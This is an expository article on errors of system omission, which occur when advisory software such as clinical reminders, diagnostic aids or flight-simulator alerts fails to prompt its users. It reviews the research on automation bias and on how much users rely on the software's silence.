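# Error of system omission: how people decide when advisory software fails to prompt a second look

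## What counts as a failure to prompt, and what silence tells the user

An error of system omission, or missed prompt, occurs when software should have prompted its user to reconsider a decision and did not. For example, a hospital clinician enters a prescription, the software checks it against the patient's record, and nothing appears on the screen, so the prescription stands. If the record lists an allergy to the drug, the missing prompt was an error. The clinician can't tell this from the screen, because nothing appears when a prescription is sound either.

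Many kinds of software do this sort of checking. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) lists spell-checkers, alarm filters in industrial control rooms, collision warnings and patient monitors. Users do not have to follow the advice, and they stay responsible for the decision. In medicine, software that gives clinicians patient-specific alerts, reminders or recommendations is usually called clinical decision support. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a broader description in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which also mentions order sets and documentation templates. An alert is a message the software sends when it classifies something as wrong or dangerous. A reminder is a message that an action is due, or that the user has not considered some possibility. "Prompt" here covers both, and either can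 fail to appear.

A missing prompt is a system failure. The user makes an omission error when they do not notice a problem, or do not act on it, because no prompt appeared. If a clinician remembers a patient's allergy unaided, the software has still failed, but the clinician has not made an omission error. This definition leaves open whether to compare the clinician's performance with how the same clinician would perform using working software or using no software. The two comparisons give different amounts of harm, as a worked example below shows.

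A commission error is the opposite case: the user follows a wrong prompt or recommendation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions from a supposed AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Unlike a missed prompt, a wrong suggestion appears on the screen, where a doubtful reader can question it.

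Researchers often attribute both kinds of error to automation bias, the tendency to use a system's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Complacency, a narrower term, means reduced checking of a system, or of what it monitors, because the system is usually right. The vocabulary comes from aviation, but *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* applies "omission errors" to psychologists who fail to act because an AI did not prompt them.

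### Four reasons for an empty screen

A silent case is a decision that the system reviewed, or should have reviewed, without prompting the user. It can arise in four different ways.

In the best case, the software is silent because it checked the decision and correctly found it sound. Most silent cases are presumably like this, so users come to read silence as approval.

Software may also stay silent when a decision is wrong, because the signs of trouble fell below the threshold at which it displays a message. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real problems. In industries where accidents have serious consequences, designers mostly set the threshold low. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, describe this as the fail-safe approach, in which the system raises an alarm at the slightest deviation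 and most of the alarms are false. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* gives a similar account of alarm systems across many fields.

The rule may also be broken, or may never have covered the case. A drug interaction that nobody wrote into the software cannot set off an alert, and hospital rules that once worked have stopped firing without anyone being told. Similarly, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a usually reliable machine-learning model may not "fail safely" on a case unlike its training data, and may go on predicting a low risk of malignancy with full confidence.

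Finally, the system may have abstained, meaning it withheld a prediction that it rated as unreliable, as some diagnostic AI does. Unless the screen shows that the system abstained, the user sees no prompt, just as they would after a sound decision.

The right response depends on why the software was silent, which the user does not know. A user who knew that the rule was broken would check as if no software existed. A user who knew of an abstention might check harder than that, because an abstention in effect marks the case as difficult. American device law relies partly on clinicians' own judgement, since under the FDA's criteria some decision support escapes regulation as a medical device only if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. When the software misses a prompt, it gives no recommendation, so clinicians have no basis to review.

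There is little direct evidence on what people infer when a machine leaves something out. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) gave 114 participants a screen of changing readings from four drones, a briefing on some of the problems to come, and a voice assistant. One version of the assistant was designed to leave out what it expected the listener to know already. It announced 94.1% of the problems that the briefing had not covered and only 55.4% of those that it had. The researchers had worried that users would take an omission as a sign that the system had overlooked something. With shortened alerts, such as "battery low" with no drone named, participants still found the right reading 95.3% of the time, compared with 97.9% for full alerts. But because a shortened alert still tells the user that there is a problem, this result does not settle how people interpret complete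 silence, when they would sometimes be right to suspect an oversight.

### Reliance and compliance

The standard way of describing how users respond to such systems comes from Joachim Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), which distinguishes compliance with a warning system from reliance on it. Compliance is how far the user acts on the system's prompts, and reliance is how far the user takes its silence to mean that all is well. According to Alberdi and colleagues, undue compliance produces commission errors and undue reliance produces omission errors.

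Both terms describe behaviour without specifying its causes, which is why Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) prefer them to "trust" in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*. People sometimes report high trust in a system but choose to work manually, and under heavy workload they may rely on a poor system that they say they distrust. Drnec and colleagues add that users often accept the absence of an alarm tacitly, so a clinician may never actively decide to rely on the software.

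In the studies that Drnec and colleagues review, false alarms reduce compliance, while misses lead users to monitor more closely and so reduce reliance. Misses have this effect only when the user notices them, and in a clinic the user may learn of a missed prompt late, through harm to the patient, or not at all. False alarms can also reduce reliance. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* mentions a simulator study in which false alarms had a benefit, because participants who had learned to ignore an unreliable warning system suffered less when it missed something.

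Wiczorek and Meyer measured reliance by having 80 students sort pictures of products into intact and faulty, first alone and then with an aid that showed either a red bar reading "Sort out" or a green bar reading "Pass". They estimated how much evidence of a fault each student required before rejecting a product. Reliance was how much more evidence a student required when the green bar appeared than when working alone.

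The students misjudged both aids. Without feedback, they relied too little on a good aid, whose green bar was right 90% of the time. Even with feedback, they used a poor aid that was right 70% of the time and that the experimenters had designed to discriminate worse than the students did. Unlike an empty screen in the clinic, a green bar is an explicit all-clear and at least shows that the aid is running, so results from green-light experiments apply only partly to missed prompts.

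### How much silence is worth

Whether reliance is reasonable depends largely on two properties of the software. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the system flags. The false alarm rate is the share of sound decisions that it flags wrongly. Suppose that 5% of decisions are wrong, that sensitivity is 80% and that the false alarm rate is 10%. Among 1,000 decisions, 50 are wrong, and the software passes over 10 of them. Of the 950 sound decisions it passes over 855. That makes 865 silent cases, with 10 errors among them. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a state of affairs once a piece of evidence is in, puts the same thing in general form:

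P(wrong | silence) = (0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.01 / 0.865 ≈ 1.2%

When this software is silent, the chance of error therefore falls from 5% to about 1.2%. When it gives an alert, the chance rises to 0.04 / 0.135, or about 30%. The chance that a silent case is sound, here 98.8%, is called the negative predictive value. It makes the software look better than it is, because with only 5% of decisions wrong, a screen that never displayed anything would have a negative predictive value of 95%.

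A dead rule is such a screen. Every case is silent, and the chance of error after silence is still 5%, more than four times what a user who cannot see that the rule is dead has reason to assume. Mild suspicion helps little. Someone who puts the chance of a dead rule at one in ten should estimate the chance of error after silence at 1.6%, which would hardly change anyone's habits. A long run without alerts is better evidence. The working software fires on 13.5% of decisions, so it would stay silent for twenty cases in a row only about one time in eighteen. If an alert normally fires once in a thousand decisions, twenty silent cases are almost no evidence that its rule is dead.

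If a careful look catches 60% of the errors present, a clinician without software finds three errors per hundred decisions checked. With the software working, the clinician finds about eighteen per hundred alerted decisions checked and fewer than one per hundred silent ones. Shifting effort away from the silent cases is therefore a good use of limited time. Alberdi and colleagues call this "normative reliance". Users correctly learn that there is usually no problem when the software doesn't prompt them, so they search less, especially when examining every prompt already takes most of their attention. They may also start to require stronger evidence before acting unprompted, because a service that acts on every faint suspicion soon has more follow-up work than it can handle.

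A mathematical model shows that even an ideal user would make omission errors. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) places the user's own evidence on a scale where sound cases average −0.5 and problem cases average +0.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. In the paper's example, the two kinds of case are equally common, and missing a problem is twice as bad as a false alarm. A user working alone should act on any evidence above −0.693. The best cutoff drops to −1.321 after an alert and rises to 0.313 after silence.

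If the aid stays silent about a real problem whose evidence falls between −0.693 and 0.313, the user's best policy is to let it pass, even though the user would have acted on it without the aid. Under the model's assumptions, about 31% of the problems the aid misses fall in this range. An omission error therefore does not prove bias. Proving bias requires showing that users gave the aid's silence more weight than was warranted, which Meyer and Kuchar express as the ratio of the actual shift in cutoff to the optimal shift. A ratio above 1 means the user trusts the aid too much.

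In the experiments Meyer and Kuchar review, people mostly fall below 1 with useful aids, giving them too little weight. They give worthless aids too much weight. Participants kept responding to warnings that had no connection with the state of the system, when the right weight was zero. This second finding applies to dead rules, because their silence also carries no information. The calculation also assumes that, for a given kind of case, the user's evidence and the aid's are independent. Meyer and Kuchar concede that they often are not. When the software and the clinician miss the same odd or faint cases, a clean result from both is weaker evidence than the formulas suggest.

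*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, finds that complacency does occur when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, in experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Alberdi and colleagues object mainly to the word "complacency", because it implies a judgement of the operator. They cite Moray's argument that the tool is often at fault, and Wickens and Dixon's view that operators knowingly depend on an unreliable aid to keep their attention for other work. These positions are closer than they look, because scarce attention makes it sensible to check silent cases less. Whether people reduce their checking by the right amount is an empirical question, and the answer varies by setting.

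### Lost benefit and induced harm

When a system fails silently, the resulting errors can be divided into lost benefit and induced harm. Lost benefit is the errors that people would also have made with no system, but that a working system would have removed. Induced harm is the extra errors that people make with a silent system, compared with having no system.

In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 decisions are wrong. Without a system, users catch 60% of the errors and leave 20. A working system flags 40 of the 50, and users correct 36 of those. They check unflagged cases less closely than they did without the system, and catch only 4 of the 10 errors it missed. Ten errors remain, half as many as before. Then the system fails without any outward sign and flags none of the 50 errors. Users have no reason to change their habits, so they still catch only 40% of unflagged errors, leaving 30.

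| Situation | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| No system | 30 | 20 |
| Working system | 40 (36 flagged, 4 unflagged) | 10 |
| System failed silently | 20 | 30 |

The failure adds 20 errors compared with the working system. Ten are lost benefit, because the working system had reduced errors from 20 to 10. The other ten are induced harm, the rise from 20 to 30, and come entirely from the drop in the users' own catch rate from 60% to 40%. If users had returned to their old habits as soon as the system failed, there would have been no induced harm. The problem is awkward because checking less was sensible while the system worked. In this example, the system still does more good than harm overall as long as it is down less than half the time. The example leaves out the harm from false alarms, which would lower that limit.

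Telling the two kinds of damage apart requires all three rows of the table, and many studies have only two. The drone experiment by Das and colleagues is one of these, because it had no group that worked without an assistant. Its comparison assistant announced every problem in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of speaking time and could only play an unspecific tone. It named none of the 332 problems that came late in a scene, and participants caught 47.3% of them. The assistant that saved its speaking time announced 83.2% of late problems, and participants using it caught 89.5%. But participants working alone might have caught 47% of the late problems, or 70%, so the results cannot show whether the comparison assistant made them worse at catching problems.

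### Missing a problem and keeping a decision

The cases raise the question of whether people miss a problem when no prompt appears, and the separate question of whether they keep a decision they have already made. The clinician at the start had chosen a drug before the software ran, and so had a choice to defend, or at least no new reason to reconsider it, whereas someone watching a panel of readings has not yet decided anything.

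According to Alberdi and colleagues, computer support can lead to omission errors because the user searches less and never sees the sign of trouble, or because the user sees it and then discounts it. For example, a reader of mammograms may wait for the software's marks before committing to a recall, and let a moderately suspicious feature go when none appears. A reader may even reverse a sound decision to recall because the software marked nothing, although the prescribed procedure forbids this.

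Most experiments test whether people miss a problem. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, the coloured bar appeared one second after the picture, normally before the student had answered, so the student seldom had an earlier decision to keep. To test whether silence makes users less likely to change a decision they have already made, an experimenter has to record what they chose before the software ran and what they changed afterwards.

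## Computer reminders to physicians: what changes when a prompt is missing

The oldest experiments on missing prompts mostly concern things doctors had left undone. In the 1970s the physician Clement McDonald wrote rules that searched an electronic patient record for situations that called for action, such as a patient on a diuretic whose potassium nobody had checked. When a rule found one, the computer printed a suggestion for the doctor who was about to see the patient. McDonald (1976), in *Protocol-based computer reminders, the quality of care and the non-perfectability of man*, tested 390 of these rules in an outpatient clinic. The suggestions included asking about a symptom, examining the patient, ordering a test, and starting or changing a treatment.

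The trial had a crossover design. According to Tang's *Postscript on the Non-Perfectibility of Man*, one group of residents (doctors in training) received reminders for about two months while a second group worked without them, and then the groups switched. McDonald reviewed the forms from each visit by hand and counted how often residents had acted on the same kinds of event with and without a reminder.

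Residents acted on 51% of events with a reminder and 22% without one, according to Overhage, Tierney and McDonald in *Clinical Decision Support in Ambulatory Care*. So for every 100 events that called for action, a missing reminder meant about 29 fewer actions. Even with a reminder, residents would not have acted on 49 of them.

McDonald's group repeated the comparison several times. *Physician response to computer reminders* (McDonald, Wilson and McCabe, 1980) found a similar doubling. The largest trial, *Reminders to physicians from an introspective computer medical record* (1984), used 1,490 rules and covered 12,467 patients over two years.

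| Trial | Acted on with reminder | Acted on without reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1976, suggested tests | 36% | 11% |
| Before 1976, drug changes after a test result | 28% | 13% |
| 1976 | 51% | 22% |
| 1980 | 38% | 20% |
| 1984 | 49% | 29% |

In another study (McDonald, Hui and Tierney, 1992), physicians who received reminders vaccinated high-risk patients against influenza twice as often as those who didn't. These effects are large, and the people who built the system reported them. Elsewhere, reminders have sometimes produced gains of only about five percentage points.

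### Overload or ignorance

McDonald blamed the lapses on human frailty and ruled out ignorance and greed. He wrote that primary-care physicians' time was already "saturated". On this account, the residents knew what to do and meant to do it, but other demands took up their time.

Several results support his view that the trouble was not ignorance. Residents at every level of training responded about twice as often with reminders, though one might expect the more experienced to need them less if ignorance were the cause. The effects quickly disappeared when the reminders stopped, and Overhage and colleagues conclude that the reminders had not taught the residents anything. In the 1980 trial, adding references to the medical literature did not significantly change physicians' responses. The physicians did not read the cited articles in response to the references, even though the researchers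 had put reprints in a nearby library.

The 1984 trial tested the idea more directly by comparing what residents said they intended to do with what they did. Intentions predicted actions only among residents who received reminders, accounting for about a third of the variation in that group. This is what one would expect if reminders work by bringing an existing intention to mind at the right moment.

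Overload can't explain everything, though. In 1976, residents who had a reminder still did not respond to 49% of events, and in the 1980 trial some of the failures to respond were defensible disagreements with the computer. Responsibility also matters. Overhage and colleagues describe a hospital trial in which preventive-care reminders had little effect on doctors who were not the patient's regular physician. Those doctors generally favoured preventive care but did not think it was their job to provide it. Lack of knowledge is not rare in clinics either. The same review reports that clinicians who lack a piece of knowledge go ahead without it about half the time. But McDonald's rules may have dealt with matters that residents already knew about. Tang suggests that the residents accepted the reminders so readily because the rules reflected their own intentions.

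The distinction affects how much harm a missing prompt does. Doctors who have used a reminder for a year should do fairly well on the day it fails if they have learned from it, but that year gives them no protection if the reminder only catches lapses of attention. Where doctors would have ignored the reminder anyway, as in the hospital trial, its absence makes almost no difference. Doctors also responded less to a reminder that came after the visit than to the same reminder during it, so a late prompt has some of the same effect as a missing one.

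### Recording a diagnosis before seeing the reminders

A resident who never ordered a potassium test may have forgotten it or decided against it, and McDonald's counts do not distinguish between the two. Diagnosis offers a better test of reconsideration, because a doctor can write down possible diagnoses before any prompt appears.

A systematic review cited by Overhage and colleagues found improved outcomes in only one in five studies of diagnostic systems. Many older programs required more than 15 minutes of data entry, so busy doctors seldom used them. ISABEL, a web-based program for paediatrics, was meant to be quicker. The doctor describes the patient in ordinary words, and the program matches the description against texts on more than 5,000 diseases and lists ten diagnoses to consider, without ranking them by probability.

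Ramnarayan, Roberts and colleagues (2006), in *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, tested ISABEL on 76 people: 18 consultants, 24 registrars, 19 senior house officers (the most junior of the qualified doctors) and 15 medical students. The researchers wrote 24 short cases, some easy and some difficult, from the histories of real children in emergency departments. They assigned 12 cases to each participant, and participants attempted cases 751 times in total.

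For each case, participants read the text, typed a summary of the important features, and recorded their diagnoses, tests and treatments. The ten suggestions appeared only after this. Participants could then add or delete items, but could not reread the case or change their first answer.

Two consultant paediatricians independently worked through the cases and named the diagnoses that a safe assessment had to include, about two per case. If a participant left out any of these, the researchers counted one diagnostic error of omission, so missing one of two important diagnoses counted as much as missing both. They later called such an assessment an "unsafe" workup. That name is clearer here because participants could make the error before any prompt was due.

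Among the 52 participants who finished all 12 cases, the average number of unsafe workups fell from 5.5 to 5.0. Students began with the most, 6.6, and senior house officers with the fewest, 4.4. Consultants began with 5.1, apparently because they wrote short lists of the most likely diagnoses and left out others that mattered. Across all 751 attempts, participants made these changes to the items that the panel considered important:

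| Type of decision | Attempts with an addition | Items added | Items deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 94 | 130 | 0 |
| Tests | 70 | 86 | 64 |
| Treatments | 49 | 58 | 34 |

Participants included the most likely diagnosis in 507 attempts before seeing the list and in 561 afterwards, and nobody removed it. Their choice of tests improved less, with a net gain of only 22 important tests, because they dropped almost three for every four they added. The suggestions were diagnoses, with no explicit instructions about tests, so participants had to work out for themselves what a new diagnosis meant for the rest of the plan.

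The longer lists also contained more irrelevant diagnoses, an average of 1.4 per case, up from 0.7, though participants added an inappropriate test in only seven attempts. Participants took a median of one minute to look at the suggestions and revise.

Three of the researchers later held stock options in the company that sells ISABEL, and they recruited the doctors from its registered users. But only six of the 76 participants had been using it weekly, so few were experienced and enthusiastic users.

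### When the list lacked the missing diagnosis

The suggestions could also miss a prompt, if they lacked an important diagnosis that the participant had left out. Ramnarayan and colleagues did not examine the quality of the lists, so there is no count of how often this happened. But they checked where the added diagnoses came from, and every one was on the participant's list of suggestions. So no participant added an important diagnosis that the list had also left out.

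That result is partly due to the procedure. Participants could no longer see the case and typically spent about a minute on the second step, which gave them little chance to think of anything new. A doctor with the patient still in the room might do better.

A second study tested the program in hospitals. *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice* (Ramnarayan, Winrow and colleagues, 2006) reports a five-month trial in which junior doctors at four British paediatric units could consult ISABEL whenever they felt unsure. The doctors again recorded their decisions first. Four consultants judged 104 of these cases from the medical records, without seeing what the doctors had decided. By their judgments, 47 workups were unsafe before the doctor saw the suggestions and 34 were unsafe afterwards.

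In five of the remaining 34 cases, the list included the missing diagnoses, but the doctor passed over them. In the other 29, the list apparently did not include everything that was missing. If so, ISABEL gave the necessary prompt in 18 of the 47 unsafe cases (38%), and doctors acted on it in 13 of them. As in the simulated cases, doctors added only diagnoses from the list, so again nobody added a missing diagnosis that the list had also left out.

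This is far below the 95% of cases in which ISABEL's suggestions included the final diagnosis in an earlier evaluation. The two figures measure different things, since a final diagnosis is one item and a safe workup often needs several. In the earlier evaluation, one of ISABEL's developers had entered the patient's details. In the hospital study, the program had only what the doctor typed, while the panel had the fuller medical record.

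A doctor's own oversight might therefore cause the missed prompt. A doctor who has not thought of meningitis may not mention the sign that would have led the software to suggest it. The simulated cases give some evidence against this, because the suggestions did not seem to vary much even though participants summarised the same case in markedly different ways. But if it does happen, the software will tend to omit the prompt in cases where the doctor has already overlooked the diagnosis.

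Doctors who decide for themselves when to consult the program can also miss suggestions they need, because feeling unsure is a poor guide to needing a prompt. They tried to use it in only 8.6% of eligible assessments, so a doctor who was confidently wrong usually received no suggestions. Yet in the simulated study, participants made slightly more unsafe workups on easy cases than on difficult ones. The hospital doctors' ratings of the program's usefulness were only weakly correlated (0.28) with how much their diagnoses had improved.

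Even doctors who wanted advice often could not get it. They tried to open the program 595 times but logged in only 226 times, because of missing passwords, slow connections and a shortage of computers. The doctors could see these failures, but the study did not track whether they then thought harder about the case.

### Why the first answer has to come before the prompt

The cleanest way to measure reconsideration is to record a decision, show a prompt and then allow a revision. Each person is compared with themselves, so differences in skill between groups can't produce the result. The researcher can see whether someone changed their mind, in which direction, and whether the prompt contained the item that changed. The method also distinguishes doctors who never saw the right suggestion from those who saw it and rejected it. Comparing two groups' final answers would have shown only the net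 difference, not the 64 deleted tests.

Many working systems respond after the clinician has made an initial decision. A prescribing alert appears after the doctor has chosen a drug, and some language models comment on a plan that a clinician has drafted.

A rival explanation for the improvements is that people do better simply because they get a second chance. Ramnarayan and colleagues hid the case text to guard against this, and they argue that the suggestions must have caused the changes because every added diagnosis was on the list. This is good evidence but not proof, because the lists held ten plausible diagnoses and a participant who thought again might have arrived at one of them unaided. A comparison group that could revise without seeing any suggestions would settle the question. The researchers considered a randomised design with a control group, but estimated that it would need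 more than 200 participants.

The first answer is also an imperfect measure of how people work without software. Participants knew that suggestions were coming and may have put less effort into their own list. But the researchers acknowledge that summarising the case and filling in separate boxes could have worked like a checklist and made people more careful. Either effect would already be in the "before" score. Because participants had to give their own answer first, they could not simply wait for the suggestions.

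### Whether performance falls below where it started

McDonald's trials and the ISABEL studies therefore measure the benefit lost when a prompt is missing. To show that a missing prompt causes harm beyond that lost benefit, a study would have to find that doctors who had lost their reminders did worse than doctors who had never had them.

A crossover trial can in principle compare residents who have never received reminders with residents who have lost them. In the 1976 trial, the group that began without reminders provided the first measurement, and the group that began with them provided the second. The 22% response rate without reminders combines the two. If never-reminded residents had acted on 25% of events and formerly reminded residents on 19%, with equal numbers of events in each group, the combined rate would still be 22% and would not reveal the six-point harm from losing reminders.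 Overhage and colleagues write that the effects disappeared, which describes a return to the old level, and they do not mention a fall below it.

Other withdrawals had milder consequences. Gehlbach, Wilkinson and colleagues (1984) sent family doctors monthly printouts of the brand-name drugs they had prescribed and the potential savings from generic versions. The median rate of generic prescribing was 14% before the printouts, 67% while they were arriving and 54% in the year after they stopped, so about three quarters of the gain remained. The printouts seem to have taught the doctors something, which McDonald's reminders did not. A monthly printout differs from a prompt during a visit because it tells doctors about a habit that they can change once and then keep.

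Overhage and colleagues describe another trial, which aimed to cut unnecessary testing by having a computer show doctors a patient's previous results when they ordered any of eight common tests. Compared with the period before the trial, orders fell by 16.8% for patients whose earlier results were shown and by 10.9% in the control group. After the displays ended, orders rose by 10.6% from that lower level, which would not have fully reversed the drop.

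The drop among control patients runs against the usual worry about complacency. The researchers suggest that seeing earlier results for some patients led doctors to look more carefully at everyone's charts. If so, help with some decisions improved their unaided decisions too, at least for a while.

None of these withdrawals closely resembles a silent failure. Doctors whose monthly printout stops arriving know that it has stopped. Residents in McDonald's clinic would probably have noticed a complete absence of reminders within a day, because in the 1984 trial the computer found grounds for about six different actions per patient. People who know their reminders have stopped can return to their old habits, but they have no such cue when one rule among hundreds stops working and the others still produce reminders.

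## Flight simulator experiments: events the aid did not announce

In a simulator, an experimenter can build an aid that announces nearly every event, leave a few events unannounced, and give a second group the same events with no aid. Nobody would switch off one rule among hundreds in a working clinic to study how doctors respond. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) used this simulator design with 80 students. Its second group provides a comparison with people who never had an aid, which the reminder trials lacked.

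Skitka describes the procedure in *Automation*, her final report to the US space agency NASA. The students' main job was to use a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol lined up with a moving target. They also had to watch a set of gauges and a map, and press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Each student flew eight flights of a little over eight minutes, with 100 such events in all. If nobody responded to a gauge, it went back to normal after ten seconds.

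Half of the students had an aid that announced events on the screen and recommended a response. Skitka warned them that it could miss events or give faulty information, and told them that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid handled 88 events correctly. It failed to announce six, and for another six it recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted. On average, students dealt correctly with this many events:

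| What the aid did | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| No announcement (6 events) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Wrong recommendation (6 events) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3%. Induced harm therefore accounts for 38 of the 41 percentage points, far more than the 3 points of misses that even a perfect aid could have prevented. McDonald's residents had less room to get worse, since they acted on only 22% of events without a reminder.

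The 3% figure makes the unaided students look more accurate than they were, because Skitka counted any button press on the unannounced events as noticing, even a press of the wrong button. On the 88 ordinary events, only the correct response counted, and the unaided students scored 82%. These students received no announcements for any event, so the six that the aid did not announce can hardly have seemed different to them from the rest. Many of their errors on the ordinary events were probably wrong responses to something they had seen.

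Wrong recommendations led to more errors than missing ones. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong recommendations (65%), and nearly a quarter followed all six. The unaided students received no recommendations, so they could not make this kind of error.

Over all 100 events, students with the aid gave five more correct responses than those without it. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, participants without automation outperformed those with it, but this is true only of the twelve events on which the aid failed. The aided students gained about eleven correct responses where the aid was right, and lost two where it missed an event and four where it gave bad advice. At these rates, about three correctly announced events make up for one that the aid misses. That trade is worthwhile when every event matters equally, as in this experiment, but not if the aid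 tends to miss the dangerous ones.

### How an event passes unseen

The usual explanation is that students find the aid announces nearly everything, so they leave the monitoring to it. They look at the gauges less often, since the joystick needs constant attention. Sooner or later a gauge enters its red zone without an announcement and returns to normal before they next look. Nothing on the screen afterwards shows that they missed anything, so they have no reason to start looking more often.

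Skitka's questionnaire gives some support to the first step. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44). On average, students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They relied on it even though they believed it missed almost one event in five, so people can evidently delegate a task without much confidence that it will be done well.

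In an interview with Aviation Today, Skitka attributed part of the effect to people's liking for short cuts. The magazine also lists three social explanations from her work: people make less effort in a group, feel less responsible for a shared task, and defer to authority. In the first two, the computer takes the place of a teammate. Deference to authority fits commission errors better than omission errors, because when the aid shows no alert, there is no instruction to obey.

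In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same attentional process, in which features of the person, the situation and the automation together determine where attention goes. This account is compatible with the social explanations, since feeling less responsible for the gauges would be one reason to stop attending to them. Its advantage is that it explains why complacency appears when people have other tasks.

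People can also look at information without paying attention to it. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An aid diagnosed faults, and students could check each diagnosis by clicking to reveal the relevant readings. When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 of 42 students followed it, and 11 of those 18 had opened every reading needed to refute it. In a control group without an aid, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly.

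In a second experiment, Manzey and his colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as students accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what they had seen. Five students had accepted the diagnosis after opening all the necessary readings. Four of them could not report the readings correctly, and three of those four remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much too low. The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing". In a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, professional pilots also tended to remember expected cues that had not been there.

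In these cases, people expected to find something specific because of a diagnosis or an earlier expectation. A silent aid creates a vaguer expectation that everything is normal, and these studies did not test whether it has the same effect on what people see. If it does, counting how often someone glances at a gauge will overstate how well they are monitoring it.

Skitka's tracking result fits the attention account poorly. If the aided students had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, their tracking should have improved, but it did not improve significantly. They also reported as much difficulty and effort as the unaided students. Perhaps the tracking measure was too coarse to detect a small gain, or perhaps the students did not apply the freed attention to anything useful.

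### When looking less often is reasonable

As the Bayes calculation showed, it can be sensible to check less often when the aid flags nothing, so a missed event does not by itself prove complacency. Moray and Inagaki therefore compare what operators check with what an ideal operator would check, an approach Manzey and colleagues adopt. In Skitka's simulator, what an ideal operator would check also depends on a time limit.

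Skitka's aid failed to announce an event about once every 11 minutes. Because a gauge stayed in the red for only ten seconds, a student who wanted to be sure of catching a gauge event had to look about every ten seconds, or 67 times for each unannounced event. An unaided student looking equally often would have found an event about every fourth time. An aided student was therefore about 17 times less likely than an unaided one to find an event on an unprompted look.

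Modest inattention is enough to produce the error rate Skitka found. A student who glanced at the gauges every 17 seconds would miss 41% of ten-second events. This is only an illustration, because Skitka did not track where the students looked, and some events were on the map.

The experiment showed that an aid changes how well people watch, but not that those students looked too rarely. That depends on how bad it is to miss an event, and the experiment set no particular penalty for a miss. The commission errors are harder to excuse, because the user knows from a recommendation when and where to look, and one glance at the right gauge would have exposed the mistake.

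Manzey and colleagues compared students with an ideal operator, but only on how they checked diagnoses the aid had already given. Over three sessions with a reliable aid, the students gradually dropped checks that were useful but not essential, while still making about 93.5% of the essential ones. This looks more like a sensible way to save effort than neglect. It also makes the errors in which students looked at information without taking it in more worrying, because an observer would have rated those students as careful.

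### Second crew members, training and accountability

Airliners have two pilots partly so that one can catch what the other misses. Skitka therefore ran a second experiment with 144 students, of whom 48 flew alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot did the tracking and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the instruments while working through multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The aid again failed to announce six events.

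Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events, or 31%, and pairs did no better than students flying alone. If two people each miss 31% of events independently, both should miss the same event only about 10% of the time. A difference that large would probably have shown up with 48 crews of each kind. Most likely, the two people in a pair did not miss events independently, because the same aid's silence led both to look elsewhere. Each may also have left some of the watching to the other.

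The experiment also tested three kinds of training. Skitka told one group that they could check the aid's recommendations against the instruments and told another that they must. A third group learned about omission and commission errors by name and learned how to avoid them, including by watching the instruments when the aid had not prompted them. Half the participants also saw the word "Verify" next to every recommendation.

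Only the third kind of training helped, and it reduced only commission errors, to 2.6 of six from 3.8 in the group with ordinary training. None of the measures reduced omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later published the same pattern for training and crews. The word "Verify" could not have helped with a missed event, because it appeared only when the aid recommended something. It is more surprising that the fuller training didn't reduce omission errors, since that training dealt directly with the problem. People may have needed a recommendation to remind them of the lesson.

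Parasuraman and Manzey conclude in their review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The omission results support this, but commission errors fell, so the conclusion is too broad.

Good intentions don't guarantee good checking either. Aviation Today describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit's alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of fire were available. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway, though they indicated on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. McDonald's residents also often failed to do what they intended.

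Accountability has a better record than a second crew member, but only when pilots feel accountable themselves. Mosier and colleagues had pilots fly scenarios with opportunities for both kinds of error. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. In a post hoc analysis, however, pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, had checked the automation against other cues more often and made fewer errors.

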